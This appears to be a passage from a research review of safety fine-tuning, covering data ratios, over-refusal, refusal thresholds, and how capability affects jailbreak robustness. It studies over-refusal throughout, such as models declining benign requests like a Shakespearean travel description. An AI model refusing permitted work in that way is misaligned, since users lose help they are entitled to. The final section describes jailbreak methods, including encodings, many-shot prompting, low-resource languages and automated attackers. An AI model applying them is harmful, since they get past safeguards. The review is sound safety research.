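In the Brazilian project, Menezes and colleagues changed the ratio by accident. They expanded the set of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusals, but kept the number of general examples at 200. General data therefore fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Raising the number of general examples to 1,700 brought over-refusal down to 23.5%, but the model still refused some people who asked how to help a friend in crisis. Increasing the helpful examples from 145 to 280, with extra weight on such cases, cut over-refusal to 11.8%.

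These versions differed in more than one way, so the team ran a cleaner experiment. It held the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples constant and trained six models with general data at 10% to 60% of the mix. Five of the six gave these results:

| General data | Harmful requests refused, of 16 | Acceptable requests refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
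| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

The drop from 11 needless refusals to 2 is probably real. The rise from 2 to 4 could easily be chance, and so could all the changes in the middle column. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40%, but they acknowledge that their tests were small, they trained only one model at each point, and the best range might differ for a larger model.

The scan also changed the amount of training. Reaching 10% took about 200 general examples and reaching 60% took about 2,700, so the last model trained on more than twice as much total data as the first. Some of the improvement could come from longer training rather than from the proportions.

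The team kept the version it had already built, whose mix was 48% general data. On a larger test, this version refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 acceptable ones. This is good evidence that the mix works for this model, but weak evidence that 48% is better than 35%.

### The same data on different models

Training a different base model on the same safety data can change the balance between harmful compliance and over-refusal. Li and colleagues trained both their instruction-tuned Llama and the base model Qwen3.5-9B on the same 2,400 examples with the same settings. Harmful compliance was 4.4% for Llama and 9.7% for Qwen, while over-refusal was 27.7% for Llama and 15.9% for Qwen. They repeated the comparison with seven other datasets or selections, and Qwen had higher harmful compliance and lower over-refusal in six of the eight cases. A developer who moved from this Llama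 to this Qwen would probably have wanted to add refusals to the training mix, even though the old mix had been chosen carefully. Two checkpoints from one training run would be more alike than these two models, which come from different companies.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested a one-to-one ratio of jailbreak to benign prompts on two sizes of Llama. They sampled 64 answers from each model to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts. They kept the prompts on which the model sometimes failed, about 2,400 per model, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers. They trained some copies only on the half of these prompts on which the model failed most often. For others, they added an equal number of benign prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers. They also trained copies using a random half of the jailbreaks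 instead of the hardest half.

| Training data | 8B: attack success | 8B: over-refusal | 3B: attack success | 3B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks, benign prompts 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random jailbreaks, benign prompts 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

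The over-refusal rates are for benign prompts that look like jailbreaks, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Mixing in benign prompts helped both models, but at the same ratio the smaller 3B model still refused much more often, and it resisted jailbreaks slightly better. The 3B model needed more benign examples, which fits Meta's broader observation that a good balance is harder to reach with a small model, but not a simple rule that smaller models need more safety data.

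The table also shows that the ratio alone does not determine over-refusal. The last two rows have the same proportions and the same benign prompts, and differ only in the jailbreaks used in training. On the 8B model, that difference changed over-refusal by 19 percentage points.

Two models can also respond alike to one training recipe and differently to another. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training both to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. After 12 passes through about 40,000 refusals, Qwen refused 83.4% of the manipulative test requests and the DeepSeek model 56.0%. Retraining Qwen with another random seed changed its refusal rate by about 4 percentage points at most, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance variation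 between runs.

Adding 5,000 general examples left the gap in place. The gap disappeared with another recipe, which used the same general data but supplied a generic refusal for prompts where the model had failed to write its own. Qwen then refused 79.5% of the target requests and the DeepSeek model 79.2%. On broader tests of harmful requests, however, Qwen gave unsafe answers 18.5% of the time and the DeepSeek model 45.5%. Testing only the target topic would have missed this difference.

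López-Ávila and colleagues then added 5,000 borderline examples, about a tenth of the new total. They tested the models on pairs of prompts that shared a subject, one harmful and one harmless. Refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 53.0% to 4.6% for Qwen and from 82.0% to 28.7% for the DeepSeek model, while refusals of the harmful prompts fell by only 3 to 4 points. The amount of borderline data that nearly solved the problem for Qwen was too little for the DeepSeek model.

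### Better examples can matter more than extra ones

The number of safety examples is a poor guide to their effect. Li and colleagues compared 2,400 randomly chosen examples from one public dataset of refusals with the full 19,000. On Llama, using eight times as much data lowered harmful compliance only from 2.3% to 2.0% and over-refusal only from 52.1% to 49.2%. Li and colleagues' own set of 2,400 examples, half of them borderline, cut over-refusal to 27.7% but led to about two more harmful answers per hundred requests.

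Bad safety data can be worse than none. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation. This kind of training can weaken refusals, and attacks on the resulting models succeeded 20.24% of the time on average. The team then added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 per run. Random examples from the Aegis dataset reduced attack success to 7.50%, while the same number from BeaverTails raised it to 59.23%.

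Zhang, Zhou and colleagues blame noisy examples. BeaverTails includes answers that people labelled unsafe as well as safe ones, so a random sample probably taught the model some harmful answers. When the team selected only refusals from BeaverTails and favoured prompts where the model's own answer was furthest from a refusal, attack success fell to 13.70%. Part of that improvement must come from filtering out the harmful answers. A simpler method that also kept only refusals, balanced across types of harm, had an attack success rate of 27.89%.

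Changing the proportion of safety data did not fix the problem with BeaverTails. In tests with mathematics as the main task, adding more random BeaverTails data made the model less safe. A small amount of Aegis data made the model much safer, but adding more sometimes raised attack success again, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of harm. Safer versions also tended to refuse acceptable requests more often.

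Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared training on prompts that a model already refused with training on prompts it answered harmfully, using the same one-sentence refusal for every prompt. On all three models they tested, attacks succeeded less often after training on the prompts the model had answered harmfully. A different base model is likely to answer different prompts harmfully, so the most useful examples may change along with the best ratio.

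The wording of the answers matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on answers that state a refusal, answers that only explain the problem with the request, and answers that do both. It found that models trained only on explanations refused fewer acceptable requests. Increasing the safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples did not change that ranking.

Training the model on answers it wrote itself can also help. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen on its own answers to about 5,000 general prompts instead of answers from another source. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in harmful answers, though the data proportions had hardly changed. They also discarded any refusals from the new answers, which may explain part of the improvement.

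These results make it risky for a team to rely on a ratio alone when tuning a new base model, because a figure such as 3% describes the effect of particular examples on a particular model. If over-refusal rises, the team may need different borderline prompts or better answers, since changing the proportions of the old data could replace over-refusal with unsafe compliance.

### The search on a large base model

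All of these experiments except Meta's used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Gupta and colleagues, López-Ávila and colleagues, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues started from models that other developers had already post-trained. Such a model may already refuse many harmful requests, so it can need far less safety data than a base model. Bianchi and colleagues and Lu and colleagues started from base models, but none of these teams compared an intermediate checkpoint with the finished model from the same run.

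The claim that a frontier developer has to set the ratio again on its final base model is therefore an inference. Meta's results suggest it, since the ratio changed between two sizes of one model family. But the same results suggest that a poor ratio may do less damage to a larger model, which separates harmful and borderline requests better. Frontier developers also work with much smaller error rates. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% of acceptable requests in Anthropic's test, and a change too small to notice in any of these experiments could double that rate.

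Compute limits how thoroughly a large developer can search. Training on the final 2,400-example set took Li and colleagues about one GPU-hour, so they could run 22 trials. Six trials the size of the Olmo 3 team's learning-rate tests would take about 55,000 GPU-hours, not counting grading.

Finding the right data ratio takes much less training when safety has its own stage. Menezes and colleagues first trained their model on 291,223 general examples, then varied only a short final stage of a few thousand. But the right ratio depends on how the model behaves when that stage begins, so a team can't finish the search until it has run the earlier stages on the final base model.

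## Why do refusal rates change when the base model becomes more capable?

Refusal rates can change even when a team reuses the same safety data on a stronger base model. The stronger model may be better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones. Its pretraining text, which now contains many conversations with AI assistants, may give it some tendency to refuse before post-training starts. The last data used in pretraining may affect how it responds to later training. The developer may also want it to refuse requests that an older model was free to answer, because the same kind of answer can do more damage when it comes from a model with more knowledge.

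These causes can pull in opposite directions, so a stronger model won't necessarily refuse more, or less.

### Two bell curves

The simplified model described earlier refuses any request whose danger score is above a cut-off. Suppose that the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a cut-off at 1, halfway between the centres, the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal are both 15.9%.

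A stronger base model then recognises harmful requests more clearly, which moves their curve to 3. If the cut-off stays at 1, harmful compliance falls to 2.3%. Over-refusal stays at 15.9%, because neither the harmless curve nor the cut-off has moved. The team can use the improvement differently by raising the cut-off:

| Distance between curves | Cut-off | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
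| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

Neither error rate has risen with the cut-off left at 1. But if half of all requests are harmful, moving the cut-off to the new midpoint would reduce the model's overall error rate from 9.1% to 6.7%.

The error rates also depend on which curve moves. The stronger model might instead get better at identifying harmless requests, which would move their curve down to −1. The old cut-off would then give 15.9% harmful compliance and only 2.3% over-refusal.

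This is a model, not a measurement, and real scores needn't follow bell curves.

### How far apart the curves are in real models

Researchers can work backwards from refusal rates to estimate the two quantities in this picture:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(15.9%) is −1. The distance between the curves is d′, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. A lower c means more refusals. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls c the "refusal threshold".

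In the example, c falls from 0 to −0.5 when the harmful curve moves to 3, because the midpoint moves while the cut-off stays at 1. Someone comparing base models by c alone could easily conclude, wrongly, that the team had made the refusals stricter.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, estimated both quantities for 13 models. They sent ten open-weight models 600 harmful and 250 safe requests under 73 system-prompt settings. The table below shows eight of the ten. Its last column, calculated from d′, gives the two error rates each model would have if its cut-off were exactly at the midpoint.

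| Model | d′ | Both error rates at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.79 | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.29 | 12.6% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.82 | 18.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.35 | 12.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 2.94 | 7.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.82 | 7.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.02 | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.98 | 31.2% |

The larger Llama and the larger Gemma separate requests better than the smaller ones, as Meta found with Llama 3. Newer models also do better than older ones of a similar or larger size. But only the two Gemma models belong to the same generation, and the gap between them is the smallest, so these figures are weak evidence for the effect of size alone.

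The last row is strong evidence that a capable base model is not enough. DeepSeek made the model in that row by training Llama 3.3 70B on examples of reasoning, and its d′ is less than half the original Llama's. Post-training can evidently undo much of the separation a network had, and even ordinary training may do this. *Refuse without Refusal* found that training on refusal statements made models rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about where to take a good photo.

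Gupta and Tanwisuth count only outright refusals. A model that answers a harmful request with a safe alternative gets no credit, so a low d′ can partly reflect the model's response style. They also tested GPT-6 Astra (d′ = 3.14) and Claude Opus 5.5 (d′ = 2.88), but on at most 30 requests, too few to rank them.

The main finding is that system prompts changed c much more than d′. As the instructions became more explicit, average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusing first than under prompts that put answering first. A team that finds the cut-off in the wrong place on a new base model can therefore move it easily by changing the system prompt, but poor separation is harder to repair.

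### Base models that already refuse

The curves show how often a finished assistant refuses, but some of those refusals may come from the base model. In 2024 the usual view was that they did not. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) held that base models don't refuse harmful requests, although their activations already differ between harmful and harmless ones. On this view, safety training teaches the model to refuse using a distinction already present in its activations.

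Later that year, *Base LLMs refuse too*, a research post on three small models, showed that refusal behaviour is also partly present in base models. On average, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. By the formula above, d′ rises from about 1.8 to 3.2, so chat training did more than lower an existing cut-off. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over three quite different models.

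One likely source of these refusals is text written by other AI assistants. Two of the three base models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, appeared after ChatGPT's answers had spread across the web, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's. For the next generation, Qwen2, the developers put instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models into the pretraining data. The third model, LLaMA 1, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half the requests, so chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were statements that it didn't understand the request. One guess in the post's discussion was that people online often write that they can't help because they don't know how.

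Some refusals occur only because the model can't write a usable answer, and these should become rarer as models improve. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) gives an extreme case. Before any tuning, its model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but a judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of benign prompts, because it mostly couldn't write usable Hausa. A stronger base model that could write Hausa would lose this accidental protection, and its harmful-compliance rate could rise sharply if the safety data contained no Hausa. A low harmful-compliance rate on an early, weak checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that the recipe is working.

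The way a prompt presents the model also has a large effect on refusals. Pythia 12B, an older open base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers as a user and an assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused all of them, often by claiming it was unable to comply. So a base model's refusal rate means little unless the prompt is fixed.

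Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the first words of an answer can determine whether a base model refuses. They supplied those words and had the base version of Olmo 3 7B continue from them. When the answer began with an apology, the model refused harmful and harmless requests alike. With an opening that is common in the reasoning examples in Olmo's midtraining data, it refused much more selectively, closer to the post-trained Olmo models, and only 0.2% of its answers to unsafe prompts were harmful. Changing the punctuation and spacing of that opening raised the share of harmful answers to 42.4%.

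Such openings get their effect from the midtraining data, at least in mathematics. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout Olmo's midtraining data and trained the model again. When its answers began with "chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. They ran this experiment on reasoning, not on refusals. For refusals, the evidence of a link to training data comes from similarities between internal activations. If refusals work the same way, a new midtraining mix could change how readily the base model refuses before it is trained on any of the team's safety data.

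The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning helps a model refuse selectively. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama was the worst at separating harmful requests from benign ones of all the models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused more benign requests when it was allowed to think for longer, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. More reasoning can help a model notice that a request is innocent, but it can also lead the model to think of ways to misuse an innocent answer. A team that adds more reasoning along with a new base model should probably measure the effects of the two changes separately.

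Some researchers now deliberately put refusals into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports on adding short reflections on safety throughout pretraining. Before fine-tuning, attacks on the base model succeeded 1.01% of the time with the better version of this method and 9.89% without it. But the same paper shows that such training can lead models to refuse harmless requests. SafeLM, another model with safety data in its pretraining, declined to describe a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

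A developer who adds data like this to the next base model but keeps the old safety mix in post-training could easily end up with a model that refuses too often.

### The last data before post-training

Text about desired behaviour affects a base model most when it is added late in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found this by adding synthetic text about AI behaviour at different stages and comparing the base models' rates of misaligned answers. This effect shows up in tests of the base model, but a less obvious one appears only during later training.

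Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, call it a pretraining imprint. They took one early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion parameters that had seen 49 billion tokens, and made six copies. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what it had already seen, from a single source:

- general web text
- web text from a different filter
- writing about norms and how AI should behave
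- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- mathematics
- synthetic educational text

All six then received identical SFT, which included some refusals, and identical DPO on general preference data. After SFT, the copies scored within about a point of one another on the usual tests of refusals, instruction following and general ability. The DPO data were meant to make answers more helpful and had nothing to do with refusing, but every copy refused less often after DPO. The drop was smaller for the copy that had been trained on safety text last.

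Lu, Tang and Cavallaro also tried RL on a simple arithmetic task, and repeated the DPO experiment with another small model. The table shows how far the refusal rate on harmful requests fell, in percentage points:

| Later training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, OLMo-2-1B | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| RL on arithmetic, OLMo-2-1B | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| DPO, Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

In the RL experiment, both copies learned the arithmetic about equally well (59.4% and 58.7% correct), so learning less doesn't explain why the safety copy kept its refusals. The Pythia result is weaker evidence because those copies had different refusal rates after SFT.

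The order of the training text also mattered. Two more copies were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, the copy trained on safety text last lost about 21 points during DPO, while the copy trained on it first lost about 36. The writing about norms gave no consistent protection, even though it had more explicit refusal language than the safety text.

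*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a similar hidden difference between models trained on the same amount of misaligned text, spread differently over pretraining. After fine-tuning on good examples, all the models wrote well-behaved answers, but they still differed when given prompts designed to draw out the misaligned behaviour.

Some teams develop their recipe on intermediate checkpoints. These have usually not been through midtraining, so their most recent training data is ordinary pretraining text, while the final base model ends on a different mix. The two models could look alike after SFT and still lose different amounts of refusal in DPO or RL. The usual quick SFT test of each checkpoint would miss this difference, so the team would have to run the later stages too.

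How much this matters for a large model is uncertain. The protection shrank as the final 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training, from 9.1 points for the checkpoint at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point result varied so much between runs that the true effect could be zero. But real midtraining is a far larger share of training. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's midtraining was about 12% of the size of the pretraining before it. If 1% of a midtraining mix that size were safety text, that text would equal about 0.12% of the earlier training, which is near the share at which the measured effect became hard to distinguish from zero.

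The protection also had drawbacks. The copy with safety text last refused more borderline prompts and lost about 0.9 points of general ability. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the answers were. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, with little benefit to judgement. It kept the cut-off low but did not move the two curves apart.

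### When the same answer does more damage

A developer may also want a more capable model to respond differently, rather than keep the same recipe. The stronger model can give dangerous answers to requests that a weaker one could not answer usefully.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safety training. It estimated dangerous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on weapons-related biology, and willingness by counting how often a model complied with openly dangerous requests. It then multiplied the two to get "effective dangerous capability".

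Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safety training hardly changed it. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests when their safety training was intact, but with up to 95% when it was removed. At 95% compliance, effective dangerous capability (accuracy multiplied by compliance rate) would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. The safety gap, which is the difference in this capability with and without safety training, therefore grew with model size.

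The raw accuracies understate the change because guessing among four options already gives 25%. Adjusted for guessing, accuracy was about 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest. Multiple-choice scores are only a rough guide to real damage, but they give a sense of scale.

The two curves show what a doubling would mean for refusals. Suppose again that half of all requests are harmful, and that one harmful answer is k times as costly as one needless refusal. In signal detection theory, the cut-off with the lowest total cost is

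cut-off = d′/2 − ln(k)/d′

When the two mistakes are equally costly, k is 1 and the best cut-off is the midpoint. As k rises, the best cut-off falls:

| d′ | k | Best cut-off | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.65 | 8.9% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.27 | 4.2% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

If harmful answers do twice as much damage and the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones no better than before, the developer has to accept many more needless refusals. If separation also improves, both error rates can fall, and the old cut-off of 1 is too strict even though the damage has doubled. That cut-off would be right only if harmful answers did about 4.5 times as much damage as before. Better separation and greater damage have partly offsetting effects on the best cut-off, so the old setting could still be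 right after a change of base model only by luck.

Dombrowski and colleagues also conclude that refusals improve with scale, because effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant across the intact models while knowledge grew. Effective dangerous capability is the product of knowledge and compliance, so for it to stay constant, compliance would have to fall by about a third from the smallest model to the largest. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't fit this trend, since it is the second largest model but complied much more often than the others. It is also the only one from the 3.3 release, so a change in Meta's post-training is a more likely explanation than its size.

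Developers sometimes change which requests a model should refuse because the model has become more capable. The clearest recent case is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models should have refused those requests, so the increase shows better enforcement of an existing policy. But OpenAI also made Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. It expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

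Anthropic has made similar decisions, partly by adjusting classifiers outside the model. For Claude Fable 5.1, it chose a "wider safety margin" in its safeguard classifiers because the model was better at cyber tasks, and accepted that they would block some benign uses. It set a looser rule for Claude Opus 5, which is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds. Opus 5 can search source code for vulnerabilities at every access level, which the safeguards on Fable 5 did not allow. A developer can adjust a separate classifier without retraining the model, so higher stakes don't always require retraining refusals.

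### Why published rates move so little

Published average refusal rates mostly change little from one release to the next, even though four separate causes can shift them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 behave similarly to its earlier models on prompts about its usage policy, and that Opus 5 is comparable to Opus 4.8. Among open models, Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and compliance rates varied less within a family than between families, even across generations and sizes. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal on one benchmark rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that post-training objectives matter more than scale, but with so few generations per family, the difference between families wasn't statistically significant.

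Some of the small changes are large in relative terms. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, harmless responses to harmful requests rise from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1. The rise is only 1.5 points, but it cuts the share of failing answers by more than half. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, against 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The extra refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. A more knowledgeable model can do more damage in the first two areas, so a stricter line there would fit the argument about higher stakes, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a side effect of training.

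Stable average refusal rates have two possible explanations. Refusals may depend so heavily on the recipe that a new base model hardly changes them, or the new base model may change them and the developer retunes until the old rates return. Release rules like Microsoft's, which don't let a candidate fall behind the last accepted release, would keep the averages stable whatever the base model does, because the developer would have to correct any large shift before publication or not ship the model.

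To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to apply last year's safety training recipe unchanged to this year's base model and publish the refusal rates before correcting anything. No large developer is known to have done this. Small experiments that trained different base models on identical safety data found clear differences, which supports retuning, but those models came from different companies or differed greatly in size. Many releases also don't reveal whether the base model is new, and refusal rates would be expected to stay stable if it isn't.

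Averages can also hide changes in particular areas. On cyber-related coding tasks, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, as it would if its threshold for refusing were lower. Refusals don't always increase between generations, so a stronger base model doesn't by itself determine the direction of change. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether new models would argue for extreme positions, such as support for radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Google's models had become worse on this test, while the other two companies' models had improved.

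Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely fixed this in its own app by changing the system prompt, and left fixing it in training to future releases. Developers who use the models through the API don't get that prompt and would have to write a similar one themselves.

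## Are more capable models easier or harder to jailbreak?

Changing the base model can make an assistant easier or harder to jailbreak, even if its refusals of plain requests stay the same. A more capable model has more skills, and safety training may not cover all of them, which gives attackers more ways around its refusals. But it is also better at recognising the purpose of a disguised request, and it tends to learn more from each example of an attack. Which effect is larger depends on the model's safety training and the attacker.

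### Skills that safety training hasn't covered

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called the first effect mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow requests in an unusual form without learning to refuse harmful ones in that form. In the paper's clearest example, GPT-4 answered harmful requests written in a common encoding, which it could read probably because it had seen a lot of it in pretraining.

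Wei and colleagues described a second weakness, competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the first two. Attacks based on the two weaknesses succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts the researchers tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 adapted from the developers' own red-teaming.

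Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. A larger model's objectives still compete, and mismatched generalisation could get worse if the model's skills grow faster than its safety data. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Developers can close a particular gap once they know about it. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried fixed disguises, including encodings, about 47,000 times each on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The disguises worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco attacked both models through their public interface, so safeguard classifiers may partly explain these low rates.

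New skills can extend beyond what safety training covers, though. Red-teamers found a recent case of this mismatched generalisation when they got forbidden content from MAI-Thinking-1 in Yoruba, Amharic and four other languages. Microsoft AI responded by translating effective English attacks into those languages and adding them to the safety data. This closed a significant part of the gap with English, but the company still considers less common languages a weak point. A later base model fluent in another dozen languages would probably need similar data for many of them.

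Long context is another skill that created a gap. In 2024, Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions and the model continues the pattern. They measured how unlikely the model found the harmful answer, using its negative log-likelihood (NLL), and found a power law:

NLL ≈ C × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of examples, and C and α are constants fitted to each model and type of attack. Each doubling of n lowers the NLL by the same proportion, which would be about 13% if α were 0.2. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the pattern on Llama 3.1 8B. The attack requires a model that can read a long prompt and learn from the examples in it, so earlier models with short context windows were much less vulnerable.

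Capability also affects how much harm a successful jailbreak can do. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% but Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%, partly because stronger models can decode disguised requests that weaker ones can't. Two models with the same attack success rate may therefore not be equally safe.

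### What larger models gain from safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size itself makes a model more robust, apart from any effect of safety training. They fine-tuned Pythia models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters on simple classification tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email, then attacked them with text that a program had optimised to cause mistakes. Even the smallest models did well on most of these tasks before the attack.

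Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one over 50 times smaller. On a task about word lengths, size made no visible difference.

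The pattern was much clearer for chat models that had already received safety training. Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, using harmful questions that each model had refused before the attack. The attack worked less often on larger models. They suggest this is probably because larger models benefited more from their safety training.

They tested this idea by adversarially training the classifiers, which means attacking a model, training it on the attacked examples and repeating. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% after five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, though each round took more computation. Larger models were also more robust to a slightly altered attack, but no model held up well against a very different one.

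Howe and colleagues then compared the costs of attack and defence. If D is the computation spent on adversarial training and A is the computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time, their results roughly follow

A ∝ D^s, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, doubling the defender's spending would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested, but it shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, defence could eventually become cheaper than attack.

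Sorting spam is very different from refusing a dangerous request, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to a modern assistant. The general finding is still useful to a team with a new base model. A larger model may need fewer attack examples, but it won't be reliably robust until the team has trained it on them.

### The attacker's capability matters too

The same model can be hard for one attacker to jailbreak and easy for another. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would agree to attack, and used 29 models as targets, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to obtain each of 50 kinds of harmful answer.

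More capable models were better attackers and, mostly, harder targets. Attack success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues measured the gap between the two with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a change of one point means more. The constants describe the median target, leaving out a few that fit the pattern badly. For an attacker that scores 62%, about the same as the strongest in the study, the formula gives these rates:

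| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 51% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 85% | 5% |

If this pattern holds, each new generation of models will be harder for people to jailbreak by hand, but a released model can become easier to jailbreak without changing, because attackers gain access to better models.

The formula can't show how much of this robustness comes from capability, because newer models tend to be more capable and have probably also had better safety training. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect heavy safety training was the reason. The three Llama 2 models also tended to over-refuse, which may have contributed. Meta's later, more capable Llama models returned to the general trend.

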